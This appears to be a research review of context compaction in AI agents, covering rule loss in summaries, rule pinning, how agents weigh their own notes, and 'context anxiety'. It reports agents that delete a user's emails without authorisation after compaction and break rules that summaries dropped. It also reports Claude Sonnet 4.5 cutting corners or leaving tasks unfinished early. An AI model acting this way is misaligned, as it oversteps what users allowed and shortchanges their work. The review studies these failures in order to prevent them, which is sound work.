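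In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and OpenClaw's summary prompt. The agent could list, read and delete emails, but its user had asked only for suggestions. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it and sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

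The summary kept the rule in only 25 of 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of these 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction, with the same summary, cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Deletions may have continued in some sessions because the summary had also changed the task. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary listed the task as deleting promotional and spam emails.

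### Rules lost in coding work

The ProgramBench tasks, in which an agent rebuilds an existing program, come with three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Salle and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 check every summary for these rules. On average, 0.92 of the three were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. The summarization prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist.

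These counts of missing rules are probably slightly low. One researcher labelled 110 summaries without seeing the model's labels. In 16 of their 21 disagreements, the model had marked a rule as present when the researcher considered it missing.

The three models differed widely:

| Model | Average rules missing per summary | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
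| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

The comparison is not entirely fair because the GPT models compacted more often, so more of their summaries came late in a run, when fewer rules were left. But both GPT models already dropped more than one rule on average at the first compaction.

ProgramBench has no user who adds instructions along the way. To study such instructions, Salle and colleagues took 44 real coding sessions from a collection called SWE-chat. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction and that still applied, and then checked the next summary for them. The summaries kept 81%, but the losses depended on the type of constraint:

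- They lost 6.2% of feature requirements, which describe what to build.
- They lost 35.9% of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases.
- They lost 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as leaving a certain file alone.

With a second, stricter model, the measured overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%, and feature requirements again survived best. The practical difference may be even larger than the measured one, because an agent can often recover a lost feature requirement from the code but not a lost instruction to pause for review.

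### Why the losses slow down

After the first ProgramBench compaction, 0.92 of three rules were missing, so about 69% survived. If every later compaction kept each remaining rule with the same probability, the share left after ten would be

(1 − 0.92/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.693¹⁰ ≈ 0.026

or about 3%. The actual share was (3 − 1.93)/3, or about 36%. After thirty compactions, the same calculation predicts that about one rule in 60,000 would survive, but about 12% did. The first compaction removed 31% of the rules. From then until the tenth, the losses averaged only about 7% of the remaining rules per compaction.

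A rule's chance of surviving a compaction could vary from run to run. As an invented example, suppose the chance is 97% in half the runs and 42% in the other half. After one compaction, the average survival is about 69.5%. After ten, 74% of the rules in the first half remain and almost none in the second, for an overall average of 37%. The average loss rate can therefore fall over time even when the rate within each group is constant.

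A rule may also be most likely to disappear in the first compaction, because the model has to pick it out of a history of at least 160,000 tokens. Once a summary lists the rule under a heading such as "Instructions", the model can copy it from there in the next compaction.

Some rules may also have reappeared. Claude Sonnet 5 judged each summary separately, so a rule could be missing from one and present in the next, for example because the agent might have found it again in its files. Sonnet's errors could also make a rule seem to reappear. It wrongly counted a rule as present in 16 of 330 checks, or about 5%. This error rate matters little at the tenth compaction but more at the thirtieth, when only 12% of rules seemed to remain.

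Differences between the models probably don't explain the gap. Opus 4.6 kept the most rules but compacted far less often than the GPT models at the lowest threshold. So most runs that reached a tenth compaction probably came from the two models that lost more rules, which should have lowered the survival rate at that point.

*What Compaction Destroys* reports a similar pattern for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its summaries kept 53% of safety rules after one compaction and 10% after five. If each compaction had kept 53% of the remaining rules, about 4% would have been left after five. In both studies, most of the rules disappeared, though fewer than a constant rate of loss would imply.

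### Why one study found 17% and another 81%

After the inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues measured the loss of rules more systematically. They wrote 15 rules, such as an instruction to draft emails but never send them, and added each rule to 150 long histories: 50 of chats, 50 of work with tools, and 50 of web research. Most histories had about 100,000 tokens. In the main test, the rule appeared once, in the user's first message, and began "For the rest of this session". After compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether the summary still included the rule.

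On average, 17% of the rules survived. That figure combines very different methods, including two that don't use a language model to write a summary and preserved almost nothing. This table shows the share of rules kept by some of the methods:

| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
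| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

Averaged over its six results, GPT-5.4-mini kept about 50% of the rules, compared with about 9% for the open models, even though its histories were about twice as long. OpenClaw's prompt, which gives constraints their own heading, usually helped, except in chats. The chats were the least realistic histories because each joined an average of 128 separate conversations, so a model might reasonably treat a rule from the first conversation as no longer relevant.

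Several differences help explain why summaries kept 81% of constraints in the real coding sessions. More than a third of those constraints described features to build, which Wang and colleagues didn't test. But summaries still kept about 63% of process instructions and scope exclusions, so the type of constraint explains only part of the difference.

A rule's position also affects whether the summary keeps it. When gpt-oss-120b summarised tool-use histories with OpenClaw's prompt, it kept 36% of rules from the first message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message before compaction. Real users state rules throughout a session and may repeat them. In the main test, the open models typically reduced 100,000 tokens to between 350 and 860. When the histories were a tenth as long, the summaries were nearly the same length and kept up to about 90% of the rules in tool-use tasks.

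The artificial rules can't fully explain the difference, because Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real requests for software changes, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them. The real SWE-chat sessions used Claude Code, so stronger models and longer summaries probably account for much of the remaining difference. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often user rules survive summarization in general.

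### Whether agents break the rules they lose

An agent may follow a rule that its summary omits, or break one that it can still see. In ProgramBench, 12 runs of Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule. Ten of them did so before the first compaction, typically in the first 30 or so steps of a run of about 1,400, so the loss of a rule from a summary can't have started those violations. Of the 21 runs of the two GPT models that broke a rule, only 1 did so before the first compaction, and 15 did so after a summary that no longer stated the rule.

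This order of events doesn't show that the omission caused the violation. The GPT models' summaries dropped most rules nearly every time, so most later violations would have followed an omission whatever their cause. An agent that is already breaking a rule may also be less likely to include that rule in its next summary, in which case the violation would cause the omission.

Salle and colleagues therefore left out runs that had broken a rule before their first compaction and checked whether the agent broke each rule between one compaction and the next. The agent broke the rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) when the summary had dropped it and in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) when the summary had kept it. Among constraints that came up again in the SWE-chat sessions, agents violated 7 of 24 dropped ones (29%) and 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%). Violations were more frequent after a rule was dropped in both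 comparisons, but either difference could easily be due to chance.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested the effect more directly. In each of nine tasks, a simulated assistant received a rule, such as not emailing anyone outside the company, did some unrelated work, and then was asked to do something that would break the rule. With the rule still in context, none of the seven models broke it in 27 attempts each. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of attempts, compared with 47% when they had never seen the rule.

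A further test with one of the models, GLM-5.1, changed only the summary. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. Omitting a rule from a summary can therefore cause an agent to break it.

The weaker results from coding work are consistent with this, because each of the tests above ended with a request for the forbidden action, whereas half of the dropped SWE-chat constraints never came up again. The summaries in those tests were also very short. When Chen lowered the word limit from 300 to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and the share broken rose from 7% to 28%.

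Compaction raised violations of company policies, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of common safety rules, such as not revealing personal data, by only 6. Models often refuse requests that would break these safety rules because of their training, so the rules are partly stored in the weights. Training doesn't give the same protection to one company's spending limit or one user's wish to approve deletions.

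### Keeping rules outside the summary

Stronger wording helps more user rules survive, but still not enough of them. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's summary prompt telling the model to preserve every lasting rule from the user. In the chat histories, this raised the share of rules that survived from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3, another open model. Users can also call a rule important or repeat it, but stating it more than about 30 times made little further difference.

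When a rule is pinned, the harness stores it separately and inserts it word for word after every compaction, so no summary can drop or reword it. In Chen's main test, this reduced violations from 30% to zero with all seven models, and the pinned rule took up only about 47 tokens. Pinning still worked when the harness pinned 15 unrelated rules alongside it. It didn't make the models overcautious either, as they completed 99% of permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was somewhere in the full history.

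A pinned rule can work better than keeping the whole conversation. Wang and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b to choose between two actions, one of which broke a rule. The model chose correctly 59–71% of the time with the full history, depending on the type of history, and at least 93% of the time when the rule came right after a summary. A rule near the end of a short context seems easier to follow than one at the start of a long context.

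The harness first has to identify which sentences are rules. Keeping the user's first message word for word, as Inspect does, would have preserved the ProgramBench rules, but not instructions that a user adds later. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived and add any lasting rule to a list, which the harness attached to every summary. The list contained 90–95% of the test rules, and the agent followed the rules in 93–96% of the two-choice tests, up from about 54% with the summary alone.

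The small model rewrites each rule as a single sentence, so it could still distort one. The test rules were also easy to recognize, because each was explicitly worded to apply for the rest of the session. Real users are often less clear, and the model is prompted to ignore doubtful cases. Wang and colleagues didn't report how well it did on the constraints from real software requests.

Their design also has no step for removing rules. Yue's instruction was meant to last only until she approved the deletions. If the list kept the instruction but not her approval, the agent might refuse to make deletions she had approved. A pinned rule can become outdated when the user changes her mind, so the harness also has to record changes to the rules and any permissions she gives.

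Some products already offer a simple form of pinning. Anthropic advises Claude Code users to put any rule that must survive compaction in the CLAUDE.md file in the project's main folder, because the harness reloads that file afterwards. Rules that apply only to certain files, and CLAUDE.md files in subfolders, enter the message history when Claude works on the relevant files, and compaction summarises them with everything else. Compaction also summarises rules that a user types into the chat, and the harness does not reload them.

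Pinning guarantees that the model sees a rule, but the model may still break it. In the inbox experiment, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions after the user had repeated the instruction. For actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting emails, the harness can withhold the tool until the user approves, so the agent can't act early even if its summary omits the rule.

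## When an agent should trust its own notes

A harness can pin a user's rule word for word because the user's message determines what the rule is. Most notes, such as "no exit through the east wall", are claims about the world that may have been wrong when written or may have become wrong since. An agent that reads such a note has to decide whether to act on it, check it or disregard it.

### Notes as testimony

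An instance that reads a note after a reset is in much the same position as someone who relies on a witness's testimony. The instance has the claim but not the screenshot, test output or web page behind it.

The instance that reads a note has the same weights as the one that wrote it, so it may find a mistaken note convincing for the same reason the earlier instance made the mistake. Its agreement is therefore little evidence that the note is correct. Repetition also adds little evidence, because ten entries based on one glance at a wall still record only one observation.

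An agent over-trusts a note when it acts on the note without checking it, even though the risk of error justifies a check, or when it sticks with the note despite better evidence. An agent under-trusts a note when it reads the note and then overrides or rechecks it, even though the note is reliable enough to use.

An agent may also fail to use a note because it never opened the file, or because the note was in its context but didn't affect its reasoning. A better estimate of the note's reliability wouldn't help in either case, though both look like under-trust from outside. The agent's written reasoning can sometimes distinguish them from under-trust. If the agent writes that its notes may be out of date and then tries a wall recorded in them, it under-trusts them. If it never mentions the note, it probably didn't take it into account.

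### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a note is true, L the loss from acting on it if it is false, and c the cost of checking it. The agent should check when

(1 − p) × L > c

The left side is the expected loss from acting without a check. Suppose acting on a false note would waste 10,000 steps and a check takes 50.

| Chance that the note is true | Expected loss without a check | Check? |
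|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,000 steps | Yes |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | Yes |
| 0.999 | 10 steps | No |

The break-even probability is 1 − 50/10,000 = 0.995. Even a note that is 99% likely to be true is worth checking here, because the possible loss is 200 times what a check uses.

Whether an agent should act on a note without checking it depends on the action as well as the note. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, give the example of a shipping address that an agent stored sixty days ago. The agent can reasonably use it unchecked to send printed documents, but should confirm it before sending something valuable. The stored address is the same in both cases, so no score for the memory's reliability could distinguish them.

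The simple rule assumes that a check always gives the right answer and that the agent would act differently if the note proved false. The paper shows that checking doesn't lower an action's expected loss if the agent will take that action whatever the result.

Checks can also be wrong, and an agent can sometimes avoid relying on a note at all. Suppose a note has a 10% chance of being false, a 50-step check gives the right answer 90% of the time, and a detour of 1,000 steps avoids the need for the note. The expected costs are:

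- 0.1 × L for acting without a check
- 1,000 for taking the detour
- 50 + 0.01 × L + 0.18 × 1,000 for checking, then acting if the note passes and taking the detour if it fails

The 0.01 is the chance that the note is false but passes the check, and the 0.18 is the chance that it fails, rightly or wrongly. With L at 10,000, checking takes 330 steps on average, while acting without checking and taking the detour each take 1,000. Checking is the best choice when L is between about 2,560 and 77,000 steps. Below that range, the agent should act without checking. Above it, the agent should take the detour without checking, because even a passed check leaves too much risk.

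Wang and colleagues built a system, AMV-Guard, that makes this kind of calculation before an agent acts. In a test that varied only the size of the possible loss, it ran checks in 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. It took no harmful actions in the high-loss cases, while a version that ignored the size of the loss took harmful actions in 64.2% of them.

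This caution also meant that agents got less done. In the main test, on simulated phone tasks, AMV-Guard spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither approved a harmful action. But an approved action went ahead in only 44% of cases. On AppWorld, a second set of simulated tasks, harmful actions fell from 19% without checks to 8%, while task success fell from 35.5% to 28.0%.

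### Why an agent has to record its checks

Suppose an instance checks a note, finds it correct and carries on without recording the check. After the next compaction, a new instance reads the same note and again gives it a 0.9 chance of being true. The expected loss is again 1,000 steps, so it checks again. In a run with 400 compactions, these checks would take 400 × 50 = 20,000 steps, twice the loss they were meant to prevent, even though every instance followed the rule.

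A short addition to the note, such as "confirmed by walking the whole wall, step 4,200", prevents this. If such a check is right 99% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the note is true to

(0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.9989

The expected loss falls to about 11 steps, so the next instance can act without another check.

The date matters because the world can change after the check. If the chance of a change is 0.1% per instance, the probability that the note is still true falls below the 0.995 threshold after four instances, and the agent should check again. Notes about the Cinnabar Mansion's barriers would need checking far more often than notes about a wall.

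### How Claude's use of its notes changed

Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote many notes but used them erratically. Although every prompt included its notes, viewers of the stream used to guess each time whether it would use them, and which part.

Claude wrote in one entry that it had "THOROUGHLY confirmed NO passages" through a barrier to the east, but it tried again whenever it came across the barrier. Some doubt was reasonable, since Claude saw the screen badly and its earlier search might have missed something. But searching again with the same poor vision added little, and the entry didn't list which tiles it had already tried.

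Claude also seemed drawn to places that its notes mentioned often. In one cave, it reached a ladder it had rarely visited, then ran back to find out where another ladder led, even though it had seen that one hundreds of times. An exploring agent should usually favor places its notes rarely mention, because it has probably already searched the ones they mention most. If it writes about each return visit, it also adds more mentions of the same place, which give it more reason to go back.

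When Claude acted on a false note despite what it knew about the game, it may have been following its prompt. Anthropic's description of the prompt, reproduced in *Claude Plays Pokemon*, includes reminders for Claude to use the knowledge base and not to trust its own knowledge.

Claude Opus 4.5 followed its notes much more consistently. Once it had written down how to get somewhere, it could usually get there again. Accurate notes therefore helped it more, but one wrong assumption could delay it for days, whereas an agent that often ignores its notes would also ignore some of the false ones.

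Suppose following a true note saves 100 steps and following a false one wastes 10,000. If p is the probability that a note is true, following notes more often helps only when 100p > 10,000(1 − p), which requires p to be above about 0.99. Below that, a model that follows its notes more faithfully would do worse unless it also checked them.

An agent can trust a note and still not work out how to act on it. Opus 4.7 used accurate notes to solve the same boulder puzzles several times, but *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* (2026) also describes a puzzle where it got stuck. Its notes and saved screenshots showed a switch to the left, yet it took nearly a day to realise that it should keep pushing the boulder that way. This may have been a failure of spatial reasoning.

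### When a record conflicts with current evidence

Models in the 2025 Pokémon experiments often relied on their own earlier text even when the screen contradicted it. *Research Notes* reports that o3 recorded the wrong position for some items in a laboratory and then spent hundreds of actions around that spot, although the items were visibly elsewhere. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made similar mistakes, but Claude was more likely to identify its earlier statements as nonsense. The models could also put permanent labels on the map, and an occasional wrong label misled them, sometimes for hundreds of actions.

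These models also trusted accurate records too little. The harness supplied the name of the town they were in from the game's memory, but they sometimes argued that this label must be wrong, and only a stern instruction to trust it completely stopped them. Coloured marks showing where the agent had already walked had little effect until the prompt included an instruction to use them for a depth-first search, a standard way to explore a maze. The models could barely make out the screen, so they had some reason to prefer written text to what they saw, but that doesn't explain why they rejected the location label.

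Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, tested such conflicts under controlled conditions with four small Qwen3 models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters). In a typical question, a current calendar entry listed a meeting in Room B, while an old note listed it in Room A. The smallest model followed the note 19% of the time, and the others almost never did.

The results changed when the note appeared newer than the calendar entry. In the hardest version, the smallest model chose the outdated answer 63% of the time and the largest chose it every time. The larger models chose the outdated answer much more often when the note was dated just one day later than the current entry. They could read the dates correctly, so the false date misled them.

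An agent is usually right to prefer a newer record, so a wrong date can mislead it. An agent that rewrites a note during compaction could give an old observation today's date. It would be safer for the harness to store the time of the original observation separately from the time of the last edit.

New evidence often invalidates an old note without explicitly contradicting it. If a user mentions starting a job in another city, an agent should suspect that its note about her commute is out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 scenarios of this kind. The best model reached only 55.2% accuracy, according to Hu and Ramachandran. Models also tended to accept outdated assumptions in users' questions.

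### Whether models trust their own text more

Several experiments have found that models judge their own output less critically than other text. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models handled the same error in their own output and in text from an outside source. Across fourteen open models, they failed to correct their own errors 64.5% of the time on the benchmark's measure of this blind spot, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026). Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced that rate by 89.3%, so the models seem to have been able to correct the errors without starting to do so. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4 was 41.4%.

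A model is also less likely to change its answer when it can see what it answered before. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked Gemma 3 12B about the latitudes of cities, gave it advice supposedly from another model, and let it answer again. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. Some of this gap is due to chance, because a model that can't see its first answer may pick a different one at random.

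The same study found that models gave advice that contradicted them more weight than the advisor's stated accuracy justified. A model that holds on to its answer too firmly when left alone can therefore still give it up too easily when challenged.

It isn't clear how far these results apply to notes, because the blind spot concerns errors in the model's own output, and a harness usually supplies a note as a tool result or as part of the prompt. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models rated their work more favourably when it appeared as their own earlier turn, but that telling them they had written it had little effect. A context reset might therefore make an agent more critical of its earlier conclusions, because the agent will read them as outside text.

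However, two other findings suggest that a reset might not have this effect. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B was less uncertain about what came next when it read its own answers than when it read other models' answers, so it could implicitly recognise its own writing, though this doesn't show that it trusted that writing more. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that nine models doing arithmetic were more likely to accept a wrong answer from a tool than the same answer from a user. An agent might likewise find its own note more credible when it arrives as a tool result.

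Hu and Ramachandran presented the same false information as a memory, a document or an earlier message. The smallest model followed it 31% of the time as a memory, 62% as a document and 22% as an earlier message, while the largest followed it at most about 3% of the time in any form. Calling something a memory therefore didn't consistently make it more persuasive than a document. None of these experiments compared an agent's own notes with someone else's after a reset, so we don't yet know whether agents trust their own notes more.

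### Which notes agents choose to check

Storing a pointer to the evidence with each fact, as Zhu and colleagues propose, helps only if the agent follows the right pointers. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six short notes from an earlier period and let them look up the source records for two of them. One note warned that a discount had hurt customer retention and that the company shouldn't use it again. A newer record had withdrawn the warning, and an agent that looked up the source would see both records.

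In the main test, six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, looked up that source only 20.1% of the time. Choosing two notes at random would have found it a third of the time. When the researcher removed the warning from the note, the models looked up the source 66.9% of the time. They seemed to treat the warning as settled, so they used their checks on other notes.

The models followed the outdated warning in 116 of 150 decisions. When the researcher replaced one of their two checks with a check of the warning, they followed the current record in 145 decisions, up from 34. They usually accepted the correction once they saw it, so their main mistake was in choosing what to check, unlike o3, which rejected what the screen showed.

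The researcher knew which note was out of date, information a real harness wouldn't have. In a similar test, though, a general instruction to prefer notes that state a limit on an action the agent is considering raised the share of correct decisions by 89.3 percentage points. Adding the date of the latest source record to each note had no clear effect on what the agents checked. When agents had four checks instead of two, they looked up the source of the outdated warning 88.7% of the time, so the problem was specific to a tight limit on checks. The notes also came from the experimenter, not from earlier instances of the same agent.

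### Notes that are easy to check

A useful note records its source, the date of the observation, how certain the agent was and when it last checked. "East wall closed" could become "East wall closed; walked along it from the north door to the south corner at step 4,200; two tiles hidden by a character." From the longer version, the next instance can see which part still needs checking.

Adding the source and date to each entry helped even the small models Hu and Ramachandran tested. When the outdated and current entries had neither, the models answered 37–49% of questions correctly, depending on their size. With both, they answered 72–95% correctly. Removing the outdated entry raised accuracy to 95–100%, but a harness can do that only if the outdated entry has already been identified.

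*Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes a product that stores notes in this form. In its example, an agent notes that a version number must match in three files, cites the relevant line in each and explains why the match matters. The prompt tells later agents to read the cited lines before using the note. If the code contradicts the note, they should store a corrected version. If the note is still accurate and useful, they should store it again with a new date, so that later agents can see when it was checked. In the preview release, notes expired automatically after 28 days.

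GitHub tested the system with false notes whose citations pointed to irrelevant or missing code, and reports that the agents consistently found and corrected them. Such errors are easier to spot than a wrong conclusion drawn from a real line of code. In ordinary use, developers accepted 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes with memory and 83% without it. This shows that the notes helped, but it doesn't measure how much the checks contributed.

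Checking one source may not be enough if a conclusion depends on a chain of other conclusions. In Wang, Wu and colleagues' *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), an agent remembers that a software library passed its security checks. The library uses a component signed with a certain digital key. When someone later revokes that key, the library no longer passes, but the announcement of the revocation names only the key. The agent's note was accurate when written, and nothing in the note or the announcement connects the two.

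The paper's system, Tether, stores the exact versions that each result depends on. If one of them fails, the harness marks the result as unsettled, which signals the agent to check it again. In simulated histories, agents with ordinary notes published 62% of the items that had failed because of a dependency. Agents with Tether published 0.3%, while making 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything. Tether's share rose to between 9.4% and 22.1% when the agent learned the dependencies and the result in different sessions.

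Tether can also make an agent repeat checks unnecessarily. It marks a result as unsettled when any component has a newer version, even if the result concerns an older version that still works. Passing a check doesn't clear this warning, so the agent may have to check again each time it reads the result.

### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

Slipstream, the system by Chen, Pan and colleagues, checks a summary before the agent has to rely on it. After ordinary compaction, the agent's steps follow from the summary, so they don't reveal mistakes in it. Slipstream obtains an independent comparison in four steps:

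1. When the context reaches the compaction threshold, a model begins writing the summary while the agent continues with its full history.
2. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has usually taken a few more steps, on average 2.1 in web searches and 3.7 in coding.
3. A judge, by default the same model as the agent but with its own prompt, checks whether the summary supports the plan behind those steps and includes the facts they used.
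4. If the summary scores at least 7 out of 10, the agent continues from it and the new steps. Otherwise, the harness first repairs what the judge found missing or wrong.

In one failure under ordinary compaction, an agent had removed calls to a function from one file and was supposed to leave another file alone. The summary included an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the program by following it. With its full history, the agent would have left the second file alone and started testing. A judge could have compared that behavior with the summary.

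Chen, Pan and colleagues tested Slipstream with models of 9 and 36 billion parameters. Its success rate was higher than ordinary compaction's by 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points in coding and 1.3 to 4.6 points in web searches. Tasks also finished 11.3% to 39.7% sooner because the agent didn't have to wait for summaries. The judge rejected only 5.4% to 8.5% of the coding summaries and 1.0% to 3.5% of the search summaries.

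A version that kept the agent working but accepted every summary achieved most of the time savings without improving accuracy, so the accuracy gain came from the judge. Judges with only 2 or 3 billion parameters kept most of that gain. However, the coding tests compacted the context at just 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, so the benefit could be quite different for a frontier model with a far larger context.

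Slipstream can catch a mistake only if it affects what the agent does next. Of the compaction errors that eventually showed in the agents' behaviour, 97% of those in web searches appeared at the first step, and 88% of those in coding appeared within three steps. But a rule about the billing code may not matter until hundreds of steps later, and a summary that omits it could still pass. The judge also compares the summary with the agent's behaviour, not with the facts. If the agent is already relying on a false note, its next steps may agree with the summary even though both are wrong.

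## Preparing for the end of the context

Slipstream lets an agent keep its full history until a judge has approved the summary. Most harnesses don't, so the agent has to prepare before its history is gone. It needs to know how much context remains, stop when little is half-finished, and work out what the next instance will need.

An agent that stops too late may run out of room in the middle of a change, before it has saved anything, while stopping too early leaves usable context unused. Suppose an agent starts to wrap up when it estimates that 20,000 tokens remain in a 200,000-token window. If its estimate is 40,000 tokens too low, it still has 60,000 left, or 30% of the window.

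### Context anxiety in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Context anxiety is an agent's tendency to wrap up work early because it believes its context is about to run out. Cognition noticed it in September 2025 while preparing its coding agent, Devin, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In its announcement, Cognition listed the way the model managed its context window among several surprising behaviours. Kellogg (2025) writes in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* that this was one reason the company had to rebuild Devin.

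Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reports that Cognition saw Sonnet 4.5 begin to summarise its work unprompted and make quicker decisions in order to finish as it neared its perceived context limit. Sometimes it cut corners or left a task unfinished even though it had plenty of room. Its estimates of the tokens it had left were very precise but consistently too low.

Cognition worked around the problem by enabling a test version of the model with a million-token window and capping its use at 200,000 tokens. The model went back to working normally. It had no more usable room than before, so the rushing seems to have been caused by the model's estimate of the limit rather than the limit itself. However, Nolan's account includes no success rates, and the million-token version may have differed in other ways.

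Sonnet 4.5 often wrote notes and summaries for itself, especially near the end of its context. These were useful because a later instance needs them, but writing them too early and hurrying the remaining work caused harm.

### Why resets helped when compaction didn't

Anthropic's engineers saw the same behaviour while building a harness that writes whole web applications, and it was why they needed resets for Sonnet 4.5. *Harness design for long-running application development* explains that after compaction the same agent continues from a shortened history rather than starting clean, so the anxiety can persist.

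This explanation is incomplete. Compaction and a reset both leave the context nearly empty, so if Sonnet 4.5 had responded only to the room left, compaction should have worked too. Perhaps the summaries suggested that the work was almost done, for example by including a plan that listed only final touches. Or perhaps the resets worked because they came between sessions that each built a single feature, as in the November 2025 harness, so an instance seldom got close to its limit. Anthropic doesn't report a test that would distinguish these possibilities.

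The post doesn't give figures for the extra tokens and time that resets take. The engineers could drop resets for Claude Opus 4.5 because it largely didn't show the behaviour.

A reset can still be a good choice for other reasons. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* suggests that developers consider a fresh context instead of compaction, because recent Claude models are very good at working out the state of a project from its files. It recommends explicitly telling the new instance to read the progress notes, the list of tests and the Git log, then run a basic test of the whole program before adding any features. Starting fresh this way wouldn't help an agent doing a web search, because its progress isn't in any files.

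### Telling a model how much room it has

According to Anthropic's documentation, the company's servers automatically insert a token count for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each request includes the size of the whole window, and after each tool call the model receives an update, for example that it has used 35,000 of 200,000 tokens and has 165,000 left.

Cognition found the model's estimates too low even though the model received an accurate count, and the public accounts don't explain why. The model may have estimated its use between updates, or allowed for work still to be done. The count probably explains why Cognition's workaround succeeded, since a model with a million-token window would presumably have received a much higher figure.

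No other Claude model gets this automatic count. The count may have contributed to the anxiety, which largely disappeared in Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.5 differs from the earlier model in many other ways, and Anthropic doesn't say why it left the count out of later models.

A model also can't tell from a token count what will happen when the count reaches zero. The agent can keep working if the harness will compact the history, but it should finish or save its work if the session will end. *Prompting best practices* warns that Claude may sometimes wrap up its work as it nears the limit unless the developer explains that the harness compacts the context or lets Claude save its progress. The guide's sample prompt tells the agent that it can continue indefinitely, that it should save its state before the context refreshes, and that it should never stop early because of its token budget.

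The guide covers current models, so Anthropic evidently still considers the warning worth giving. It also lists early stopping in long agent prompts as a topic for Claude Haiku 5.5, but doesn't link it to the context limit. Cognition's experience seems to have improved. Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier* says Cognition trusts Claude Fable 5 to work through the night, though a marketing page is weak evidence that the anxiety has gone.

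For many newer models, developers can switch on a different kind of countdown. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an allowance for all the work that follows one user message, including reasoning, tool calls and their results. In its example, an agent gets 100,000 tokens to check some code for security problems:

| Request | New tokens counted | Budget left |
|---|---|---|
| The model reasons and calls a tool | 5,000 | 95,000 |
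| It reads the result and calls another tool | 6,800 | 88,200 |
| It reads the second result and writes its report | 7,200 | 81,000 |

The harness resends the whole history with each request, but each piece of text counts toward the budget only once. Compaction on Anthropic's servers doesn't refill the budget, so an agent can have a nearly empty context and almost no budget left, or the reverse. If a developer's own code compacts the context, it has to pass on the remaining budget, or the countdown starts again from the full amount.

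A task budget is meant to make the model wrap up as the budget runs down. Sonnet 4.5 did something similar unprompted, but here the developer wants it. The model also reasons less as the budget shrinks, so a budget that is too small could lead it to cut the same corners. Anthropic advises developers to measure how many tokens their tasks normally use and to start with a budget that would cover 99% of those tasks.

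Neither Anthropic nor Cognition has published success rates with and without a token count. The figure can change what a model does, and in Cognition's case an inflated figure worked better than the real one. Whether an accurate count helps probably depends on whether the model also knows what happens when it reaches the limit.

### Compacting at the limit or on a schedule

Most harnesses summarize the context only when it is nearly full. This keeps details available as long as possible, but it also keeps failed attempts and outdated results, and summarization may interrupt the agent at any point in its work.

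Even so, compacting at the limit is often better than stopping there. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou et al., 2026) tested two open models with and without compaction, using context windows of 64,000 and 80,000 tokens. On repairs to real software, compaction raised the success rate from 47.3% to 50.5% for the smaller model and from 57.8% to 59.8% for the larger one. On difficult command-line tasks, the smaller model's success rate fell from 14.6% to 13.5% with compaction, while the larger model's rose from 18.0% to 21.3%. Most of these differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

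Other harnesses compact on a schedule, such as after every 16,000 tokens. This removes old material sooner, but compaction happens regardless of whether the agent has just finished a subtask or is halfway through a calculation.

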